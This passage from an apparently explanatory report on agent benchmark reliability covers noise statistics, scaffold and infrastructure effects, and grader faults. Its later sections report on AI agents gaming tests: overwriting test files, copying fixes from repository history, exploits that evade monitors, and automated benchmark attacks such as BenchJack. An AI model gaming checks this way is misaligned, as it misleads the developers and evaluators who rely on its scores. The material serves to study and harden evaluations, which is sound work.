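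The 2.2 points cover task noise as well as run noise. The standard deviations in the table cover only run noise, because every benchmark run used the same 500 tasks. Miller's analysis separates the two:

SE² = (V + W/K) / n

Here V is the variance across tasks of pᵢ, the agent's true chance of success on task i. W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the run noise of a single attempt, and K is the number of attempts per task. More attempts shrink only the second term. Run noise accounts for roughly half of the variance of a single-attempt score for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym and about a quarter for Devstral-2 with nano-agent.

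Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual standard error formula estimates uncertainty poorly on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. For example, if an agent solves all 50 tasks in a benchmark, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the agent is certain never to fail.

### Pairing, clusters and crowded leaderboards

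Agents tend to find the same tasks hard, and a tester can use this to get a more precise comparison from the same data. Instead of comparing two averages, the tester takes the difference between the agents' results on each task and calculates the standard error of those differences. If ρ is the correlation between the two agents' results across tasks,

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

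Suppose agent A solves 310 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 300. Both solve 250, A alone solves 60 and B alone solves 50. Only the 110 tasks on which they disagree contribute to the gap of 2 points. The gap's standard error is 2.1 points when results are paired by task, compared with 3.1 without pairing. With pairing, a gap of about 4 points would be significant, so the 2-point gap here still isn't. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, but pairing requires results for each task, and many leaderboards publish only averages.

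Related tasks have the opposite effect. If many tasks involve the same code repository or simulated company, an agent that handles it badly fails many of them together, so the benchmark contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. A clustered standard error accounts for this by treating each group of related tasks as a unit. In tests on Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, from 0.44 to 1.34. For groups of m equally correlated tasks, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation within a group. With 500 tasks in groups of ten and r = 0.2, the 2.2 points become 3.7.

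Repeated attempts at the same task also form a cluster. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 programming problems. Treating each model's 495 attempts as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about these 99 problems alone. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

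A leaderboard also involves many comparisons at once. If 15 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, corrected for this in one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

### Choosing the number of runs in advance

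Power analysis works out how large a test must be to have a good chance of detecting a given difference. The convention is an 80% chance of detection (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If σ is the standard deviation between benchmark runs and Δ the true gap, each agent needs

n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ)²

benchmark runs. With σ = 1.5 points, this gives 9 benchmark runs for a gap of 2 points and 36 for a gap of 1, because halving the gap quadruples the number. The noise matters as much. Across the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, from 0.7 to 1.8 points, a one-point gap needs between 8 and 51 benchmark runs. A gap of 5 points needs two at the median.

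These numbers apply to a comparison on the same 500 tasks. Nine benchmark runs can show that one agent beats another on SWE-bench Verified, but not that it would win on 500 other repository issues. Miller's version of the calculation includes the noise from the choice of tasks. In one example with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited attempts would reduce it only to about 6.6. In another example with no run noise, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. Both examples assume that the models' true chances of success have a correlation of 0.5 across questions. The correlation is probably higher for two versions of one agent, so comparing them would take fewer tasks.

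### One coding task, 52 times per agent

A team that wants an agent for one job can't average over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this situation in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, using one task in which the agent improves a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score is the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. The starting program scored 0.7148. They combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models to make six agents, and ran each agent on the task 52 times.

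Almost every run improved the program, but the agents were hard to rank. Their averages ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, which is smaller than the median standard deviation between runs of the same agent (0.0107). When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents with the same model on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. By the power formula, telling the best scaffold from the worst on a given model would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Those figures are probably too low, since they use the widest gaps observed. Each of these runs is also a single attempt, whereas nine benchmark runs on SWE-bench Verified involve 4,500 attempts.

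Replacing one of the models with a larger one from the same family raised the average by 0.0091, a difference detectable with 21 runs of each. With only one run of each, the smaller model would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

A team that only needs a good program can run an agent three times and keep the best result, chosen on separate data. This raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as using the larger model did. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had first rejected ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, for breaking the task's data rules. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code, so even 52 runs per agent give a precise answer only for the data in the test.

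### Is repetition worth the cost?

Comparing two agents on 500 tasks takes 9,000 attempts if each agent runs the benchmark nine times, and 36,000 if each runs it 36 times. At just under $2 per attempt, the average in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard study, these comparisons would cost about $17,000 and $66,000. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that this is an obstacle for academic groups, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. That may hold for a company choosing a model for millions of users, but it is less convincing for a research group that would spend its whole budget on one comparison.

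Only small gaps take many runs to detect, and they may not be worth detecting. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a team would switch agents only for a gain of 5 points, two benchmark runs of each agent are enough at the median noise level, at least for a claim about those tasks.

Running more tasks often reduces error more than repeating the same tasks for the same money. Suppose an agent's true average is 60% and run noise makes up half of the variance of a single attempt. Running 500 tasks once gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while running 50 of them ten times, for about the same money, gives 5.1. Zhou and colleagues found even less benefit from repetition, because on average their models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval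 by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. They recommend measuring run noise with a pilot of two or three attempts per task, then adding tasks. Their models wrote each program in a single pass at a low temperature, so the figures may not apply to agents. Based on the earlier estimates for SWE-bench Verified, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by about 14% for Devstral-2 with nano-agent and about 29% for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym.

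New tasks also cost money to write and check. According to Zhou and colleagues, the best number of attempts per task is √(W · c_task / (V · c_attempt)), where W and V are the variances from run noise and task noise, and c_task and c_attempt are the costs of one new task and one attempt. With the noise they measured, the best number is about five when a task costs a hundred times as much as an attempt. At the same cost ratio, it is ten if run noise and task noise are equal, as they roughly are for DeepSWE-preview.

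## Why do testers get different scores for the same model?

Bjarnason and colleagues found that chance alone can shift an agent's score by a few points between identical benchmark runs. Published scores for one model can differ by much more, because testers rarely use identical conditions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model were about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't decide which to cite. The two testers had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold's version labels had changed in the meantime.

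### Access to the model

Testers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive replies. Many companies offer the same open model this way, and the choice of provider can change the score. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and changed only the provider. GLM-4.6's accuracy ranged from about 80% to below 40%, according to the chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

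Many of the causes Epoch AI lists are faults in the service. Some providers rejected requests that came too quickly, returned empty or truncated answers, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, an intermediary, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. For its own leaderboard, it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score, so the same provider could score much higher there.

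The API format also affects scores. The developer MiniMax reports that its model scores 23 points higher on τ-bench through the company's own API than through the generic format that most providers support. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. Both figures come from companies that want testers to use their interfaces, but the ARC-AGI-3 results below make large effects plausible.

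Prompts and sampling settings seem to matter less, at least for simple question sets. Four common implementations of GPQA Diamond word the question differently, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. It found that this spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs with one setting varied about as much, though The Decoder attributes the spread to the settings. Agents are more sensitive to wording. For example, the prompt described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* includes a warning not to change the tests. Without it, a model might rename a method, update the tests to match, and then fail the original tests that the grader uses.

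### How much the scaffold changes

Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) compared the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Changing the scaffold shifted the same model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it also changed the ranking of the models.

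A scaffold can also hide differences between models by doing the difficult part of the task. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service and cleans them. In the original version, fixed code in the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. Separately, the grader checked the format of submissions but gave invented records the same marks as correct ones.

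The team then left these decisions to the model and compared its submission with the true records. The scores of eight models that had looked alike now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two older open models. Fixing the grader alone would not have separated the models, because the old scaffold produced identical submissions whichever model it used. The weakest models may have scored 0 without making bad decisions, because the new version also requires a model to write out every cleaned record itself, and some may have failed at that.

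Even scores from the same tester can stop being comparable over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch retested the key models and removed the older results from its default chart.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the setup around the model was different. ARC Prize calls the two setups harnesses, but they function as scaffolds because they determine what the model can see before each move in a game.

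The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

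The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses both features in its products. When OpenAI turned both on for Sol, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

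ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

| Harness | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but a large one with the Standard harness, where Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps.

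ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness as the like-for-like score because that harness gives models from every provider the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

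### Time limits and machines

A coding agent installs software and runs programs on the tester's machine, so whether it finishes can depend on the machine's speed and memory. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the limits on memory and on the agent's time raised pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2 by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks, such as training a text classifier, that agents solved reliably once they had enough time. Slow replies from the model's provider and slow downloads also count against the agent's time limit. Slow downloads become more common if a tester runs several tasks at once over one network connection.

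Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the machine setup can change scores by more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources. ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), reports that agents scored 6 points higher with the most resources than with the fewest. Up to about three times the specified amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agents' ability. Beyond that, the extra resources let agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

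Memory limits can also favour one model over another. Some models start by installing large software packages, which works only on a machine with plenty of memory. On a smaller machine, they can run out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write code for the necessary mathematics themselves. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

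The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. It ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose a level that did not affect the scores. Agents now run into fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

### Which tasks count

Testers often leave out tasks that don't work on their machines. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI uses 484. The effect is probably small in this case, since Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

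Removing faulty tasks can have a much larger effect. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 13 models on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. They began with tasks that almost no agent solved, especially those on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Language models then judged from the logs whether each result should have counted as correct. The team also checked the tasks by hand and rejected 25 because the expected answer broke the airline's rules, the customer's instructions were ambiguous, or the database or grading was wrong.

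Without those tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original figure understated the agents' performance by nearly half. The two averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the rejected tasks. Removing tasks that nearly every agent failed was bound to raise the score, so the finding depends on the manual checks. Another team had independently found many of the same faults, which supports those checks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but in the logs GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the rules forbid.

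On live websites, tasks change even if nobody edits the benchmark. Owners redesign pages, products sell out, and sites start to block automated visitors. Kirgis and colleagues list pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out, among the recurring obstacles for web agents. Two testers who run the same tasks a month apart may face different conditions, and neither can repeat the other's test. Working copies of websites, such as those in WebArena, avoid this problem but are less realistic.

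### Errors in the testing software

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated results on two public leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench, from their published files, without running any agents. Liu found four kinds of error that produced believable numbers.

The first concerns HAL's results for nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, HAL's general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than a scaffold written for the benchmark. The grader runs only if the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, so the grader checked only 51% of its runs, compared with 98% for the other scaffold. HAL stored the unchecked runs as failures. When Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to those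 runs, the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap disappeared.

Not all of these recovered successes are evidence of skill, because most of the gain came from tasks in which a correct run leaves the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing could also pass those tasks. On tasks that require a database change, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 runs that newly passed contained the required change.

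A different fault inflated many of HAL's cost figures. HAL's logging software recorded some model calls at two levels, and HAL added both. The reported cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 appears on the leaderboard at $149.98, although it cost $74.99. Because the error affects some agents more than others, it can move them on or off HAL's frontier of accuracy and cost. Dollar comparisons from that leaderboard are provisional until the team recalculates the costs, which it had not done by November 3, 2026.

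Liu also found actions in HAL's logs that the agent never took. To check a run, τ-bench's grader replays the correct actions in the same environment, and HAL saved these as the agent's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these records, the agent had made no tool calls, but HAL logged the complete correct sequence. Anyone who studies these logs or trains a model on them would credit the agent with actions the grader took.

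The errors on τ²-bench arose when Liu regraded saved runs with newer versions of the grader to keep old and new results comparable. One correct, publicly announced fix moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth on the banking tasks. New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed the verdict on 77 of 800 runs. On the telecom tasks, the software misidentified the type of four files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. It still produced a score for each file, but those scores were 59 to 82 points lower than before.

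HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors on their leaderboard and added warnings in October 2026, but the archived results remain unchanged. Liu's first count missed 73 runs that the grader had checked, and he later published a correction. Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are, but they do show that releasing code and logs isn't enough to catch them if nobody recalculates the results.

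### One scaffold for all models, or the best one for each?

If every model uses the same scaffold, developers can't raise a model's score by writing better software around it, and other testers can repeat the comparison more easily. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models, and warns that customised scaffolds encourage tuning to the benchmark. ARC Prize also wants its test to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system for one task. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made scaffold scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

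That result is a good argument against scaffolds written for particular games, but a weaker one against the Provider Adapter, because its memory features are useful for any long task.

The case for using each model's best scaffold is that customers use models through products such as Claude Code and Codex, which developers adapt to their own models, rather than in a minimal test setup. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its products. A generic scaffold would also lead testers to underestimate the most a model can do, which matters, for instance, when they are judging whether it is dangerous. And a shared scaffold doesn't affect every model equally. If it discards earlier reasoning, a model trained to build on that reasoning probably loses more than one that wasn't.

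Nobody can know that they have found the best scaffold for a model. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but TNW reports that it cleared every level with a scaffold that Nvidia built. A high score may therefore reflect more work on the scaffold. Commercial products also change too often for others to repeat the test easily.

A fixed scaffold is better for studying differences between models, as long as it leaves the important decisions to them and doesn't disable features they were trained to use. Buyers choosing a product should compare complete products. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score, and Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent tool.

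### What a report must state

Benchmark papers often omit details that readers need to explain why scores differ. Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older question or coding sets. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for what it disclosed about the benchmark version, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38, and the others, which were not scored on the scaffold field, averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models. None gave a digest for its container image, the packaged copy of the environment. A digest is a fingerprint of the image's exact contents. Some papers gave only a label, which the maintainers can later attach to a different image.

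A single auditor scored the papers, and several decisions were close. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the extra scaffold field lowered the agent papers' average, but their table implies an average of about 0.36 without it. The audit also covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how well developers document the scores they publish today.

Some recent reports are much more complete. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified explains which tasks Epoch excludes and why, describes the tools and token limits, and dates every change to the setup. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs faster, names the processor and gives the memory and time limits. It excludes runs interrupted by an outside API failure but counts those in which the agent ran out of memory.

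Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a template for such reports. It has no entry for processor cores or memory, which the Terminal-Bench experiments show to be necessary, or for the share of runs that the grader checked, which Liu recommends. With those additions, the minimum is:

| Part of the test | What the report must state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version, provider, API and date of the test |
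| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and maximum length of a reply |
| Scaffold | Name and version, full prompt, tools, and how it handles earlier reasoning and long histories |
| Environment | Digest of the container image, processor cores, memory, network access and number of tasks run at once |
| Limits | Maximum steps, tokens and time for each task |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, number of tasks, and any exclusions with the reasons |
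| Grading | Version of the grader, any model that judges answers or plays the user, and the share of runs that the grader checked |
| Attempts | Number per task, how the score combines them, and how it treats crashes, timeouts and API errors |
| Cost | Input, output and cached tokens, with dollar prices and their date |

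## Do the tests reward the right thing, and what if agents cheat?

A tester can document every setting and still publish a misleading score if the tasks or the grader are faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that returns an empty reply and stops. The program scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, slightly more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

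The program passes because some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, and an empty reply leaves it unchanged too. On the retail tasks, which contain fewer impossible requests, the same program scores 6%. A second program, which prints the entire database, scores 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because on a few tasks the grader only searches the agent's messages for a piece of text.

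Both programs do the same thing on every attempt, so their pass^5 equals their pass@1. On the airline tasks, their pass^5 is far above the 20.8% average for the models in Kirgis and colleagues' study. For the impossible requests, the database comparison does not capture whether the agent understood the task, although *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it as a rigorous criterion that does.

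### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful score. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. In short:

target capability ⇔ task completed ⇔ pass from the grader

Each link can fail in ways that raise scores or lower them. A task may have a shortcut that lets an agent pass without the capability being tested, or it may be impossible even for an agent that has the capability. The grader may pass bad work or reject good work. These errors can offset each other, so a benchmark with several faults can still produce a believable average.

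The empty reply shows that the two conditions can be hard to separate. Zhu and colleagues use it as an example of poor task validity, but the checks τ-bench fails because of it are for outcome validity. If the task is to refuse the request, outcome validity is poor because the grader accepts silence. If the task is only to leave the database alone, task validity is poor because an agent can do that without knowing the rules. A designer could fix the problem by also checking that the agent told the customer why the change is impossible.

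### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions for people who build or use benchmarks. Some concern the task, such as whether the environment resets fully between runs and whether the agent can reach the answers. Others concern the grader, such as whether a text match distinguishes "refundable" from "not refundable". A third group concerns what the developers disclose, including the score of a trivial agent.

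The team collected 17 agent benchmarks that large AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won conference awards. It applied the checklist to ten with public code, favouring popular ones and covering every type of task. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Because the team favoured popular benchmarks, these counts can't be used to estimate how common faults are in general. Obscure benchmarks may well be worse, since fewer people have looked for their faults.

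The worst case was SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. Agents could overwrite the benchmark's test files with tests that always pass and score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

KernelBench tests how well agents write fast routines for graphics processors. Its grader runs each routine on random numbers and compares the output with a reference. It never varies the size or memory layout of the input, so a routine that fails on other sizes or layouts can pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined routines from an earlier study and found that the grader had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. That figure comes from one collection of routines, and another agent's code might fail less often.

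OSWorld, by contrast, underestimated performance. In its web browser section, 13 of the 46 tasks no longer worked because live websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 points, the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause.

The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For one kind of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log without checking that the database had executed it. This overstated performance by 32.5 points. For another kind, agents passed so consistently in trials that the team suspected a bug. The team found that agents could trigger the grader's signal directly, without attacking the application. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues put the benchmark's total overestimate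 at 33 points.

Repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 showed that errors in the benchmark had lowered scores on some tasks and raised them on others. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports average pass rates on 24 tasks before and after the changes in version 2.1. Rates rose on 14 tasks, fell on nine and stayed the same on one. One programming task went from 5% to 80%. The largest fall, from 53% to 37%, was on a task whose grader had accepted wrong outputs because a faulty setup left it without a correct answer to compare them with. Many of the smaller changes are probably due to chance. Pass rates on the 24 tasks rose by about 11 percentage points on average, which is equivalent to about 3 points across all 89 tasks in the benchmark.

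### What the percentages in three audits mean

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

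Most of the faults made the tests too demanding. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one specific solution. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, while the tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

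An agent that fails all 82 faulty tasks can score at most about 84%. To score higher, an agent has to guess the hidden requirements or have seen the original solutions. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit, so there was little room to improve without doing either.

The choice of sample also limited which faults the engineers could find. If a task's tests were too lenient, o3 would probably have passed it every time, so the task would not have entered the audit. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found lenient tests in about 5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. In one of these tasks, the code must handle missing values in two columns of data. The test only removes values from both columns at once, so it passed a patch that stops with an error when one column has more missing values than the other.

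OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after the first audit, but withdrew that advice after a second. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks, and only those received a closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The true share could be higher, because the other 445 tasks had no such review. It could also be lower, if knowing that a task had been flagged made reviewers more likely to judge it broken.

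The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top score means 587 passes, but only 531 tasks are sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers' count. The top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers are right. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, since the engineers considered them the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The other passes may include good guesses, remembered solutions and cheating.

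The 24 faulty airline tasks in τ-bench are out of the full set of 50, so that figure describes the benchmark more directly than 59.4% describes SWE-bench Verified. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the reasons for excluding the 24, including wrong passenger details in the answer key, expected actions that break the airline's own rules, ambiguous descriptions, and requests for dates that have already passed. *SABER* (2025) describes a separate check of the airline and retail domains, which found that retail customers may ask to pay with "the credit card" when several cards are on file. That project kept all the tasks and corrected the faulty ones in a version called τ-bench Verified.

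Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost no agent solved. Although this is a good way to find tasks that reject correct work, it is poorly suited to finding tasks that reward doing nothing. The published reasons for excluding a task don't include accepting empty replies either, so a cleaned set may still contain tasks that a program can pass by returning an empty reply.

### How training can teach an agent to exploit faults

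Such faults matter more if developers use the same grader for training. Suppose an agent exploits a fault in a share q of its attempts and works honestly in the rest. The exploit always passes, and honest work passes with probability p. The expected reward is

J = q + (1 − q) · p

The derivative of J with respect to q is 1 − p, so exploiting the fault more often increases the expected reward on every task that honest work doesn't always solve.

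The update formula given earlier has the same effect. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard task, and seven honest attempts fail while one exploit passes. The mean reward is 1/8, so the exploit gets a weight of +0.875 and each honest failure gets −0.125. If the honest attempts had passed too, the exploit would have gained nothing. Hard tasks therefore reinforce exploits the most. Tests that reject correct solutions also increase the exploit's weight, because they lower p.

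Training can reinforce an exploit only after the agent has tried it. After that, catching it some of the time may not prevent reinforcement. If a monitor detects 80% of exploits and scores them as failures, an exploit still passes 20% of the time. The agent then does better by cheating on any task it would solve honestly less than 20% of the time. Only the exploits the monitor misses continue to earn rewards.

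There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can encourage exploits in practice, but it doesn't seem to make them inevitable. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which reinforcement learning made models more responsive to a grader's preferences relative to what the user or developer intended. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found no clear relation between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and attributes much of the behaviour to the details of alignment training. In another cited test of 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for the newest Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

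### An automated attack on ten benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, tried to find exploitable faults in benchmarks before agents do. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark grades runs, search for eight kinds of fault, and write an exploit that aims for the highest score without solving any task. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official software and may use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

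BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks in the study and near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied. On SWE-bench Verified, nine lines of code made almost every test report a pass, because the tests run in a container where files the agent created can remain.

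The tool reported 219 faults. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The most damaging occurred where the agent and the grader shared an environment, or where the grader accepted results that the agent could alter.

These scores show what a deliberate attacker who has studied the grader's code can achieve, not how often ordinary agents cheat. Some ordinary agents do cheat. Wang and colleagues report that the model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the repository's history. They also report that METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, found reward hacking in more than 30% of runs by two models. The rate evidently depends a great deal on the tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues, who describe METR's results more fully, give a rate of over 30% on research engineering tasks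 but only 0.7% on a general set.

Wang and colleagues also misdescribe OpenAI's first audit. They cite it as evidence that incorrect solutions pass the tests, when OpenAI mainly found that the tests rejected correct ones. Rejecting correct solutions is also a fault, but an agent can't easily exploit it to raise its score.

Zhu and colleagues had assessed four of the ten benchmarks with the Agentic Benchmark Checklist a year earlier. They concluded that agents could not reach the answers in any of the four, and they recorded finding no vulnerabilities in SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench or OSWorld. BenchJack then exploited nearly every task in all four, and a main fault in MLE-bench and WebArena was that the agent could reach the answers. The reliability of a checklist depends on how thoroughly assessors search for flaws, and attempting an attack seems to be a much more thorough search.

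### Cheating in 1,518 runs

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured how often agents cheat when they can. They used 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark made from hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a secret text by breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a program. People have published solutions online, and the agents had a web search tool they could use to look for them.

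The team ran each of 22 models once on every puzzle with each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the answer from the test's files. The severe prompt warned that the test was monitored, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The analysis leaves out one model's 23 runs with the standard prompt because the model ended most of them without attempting the puzzle.

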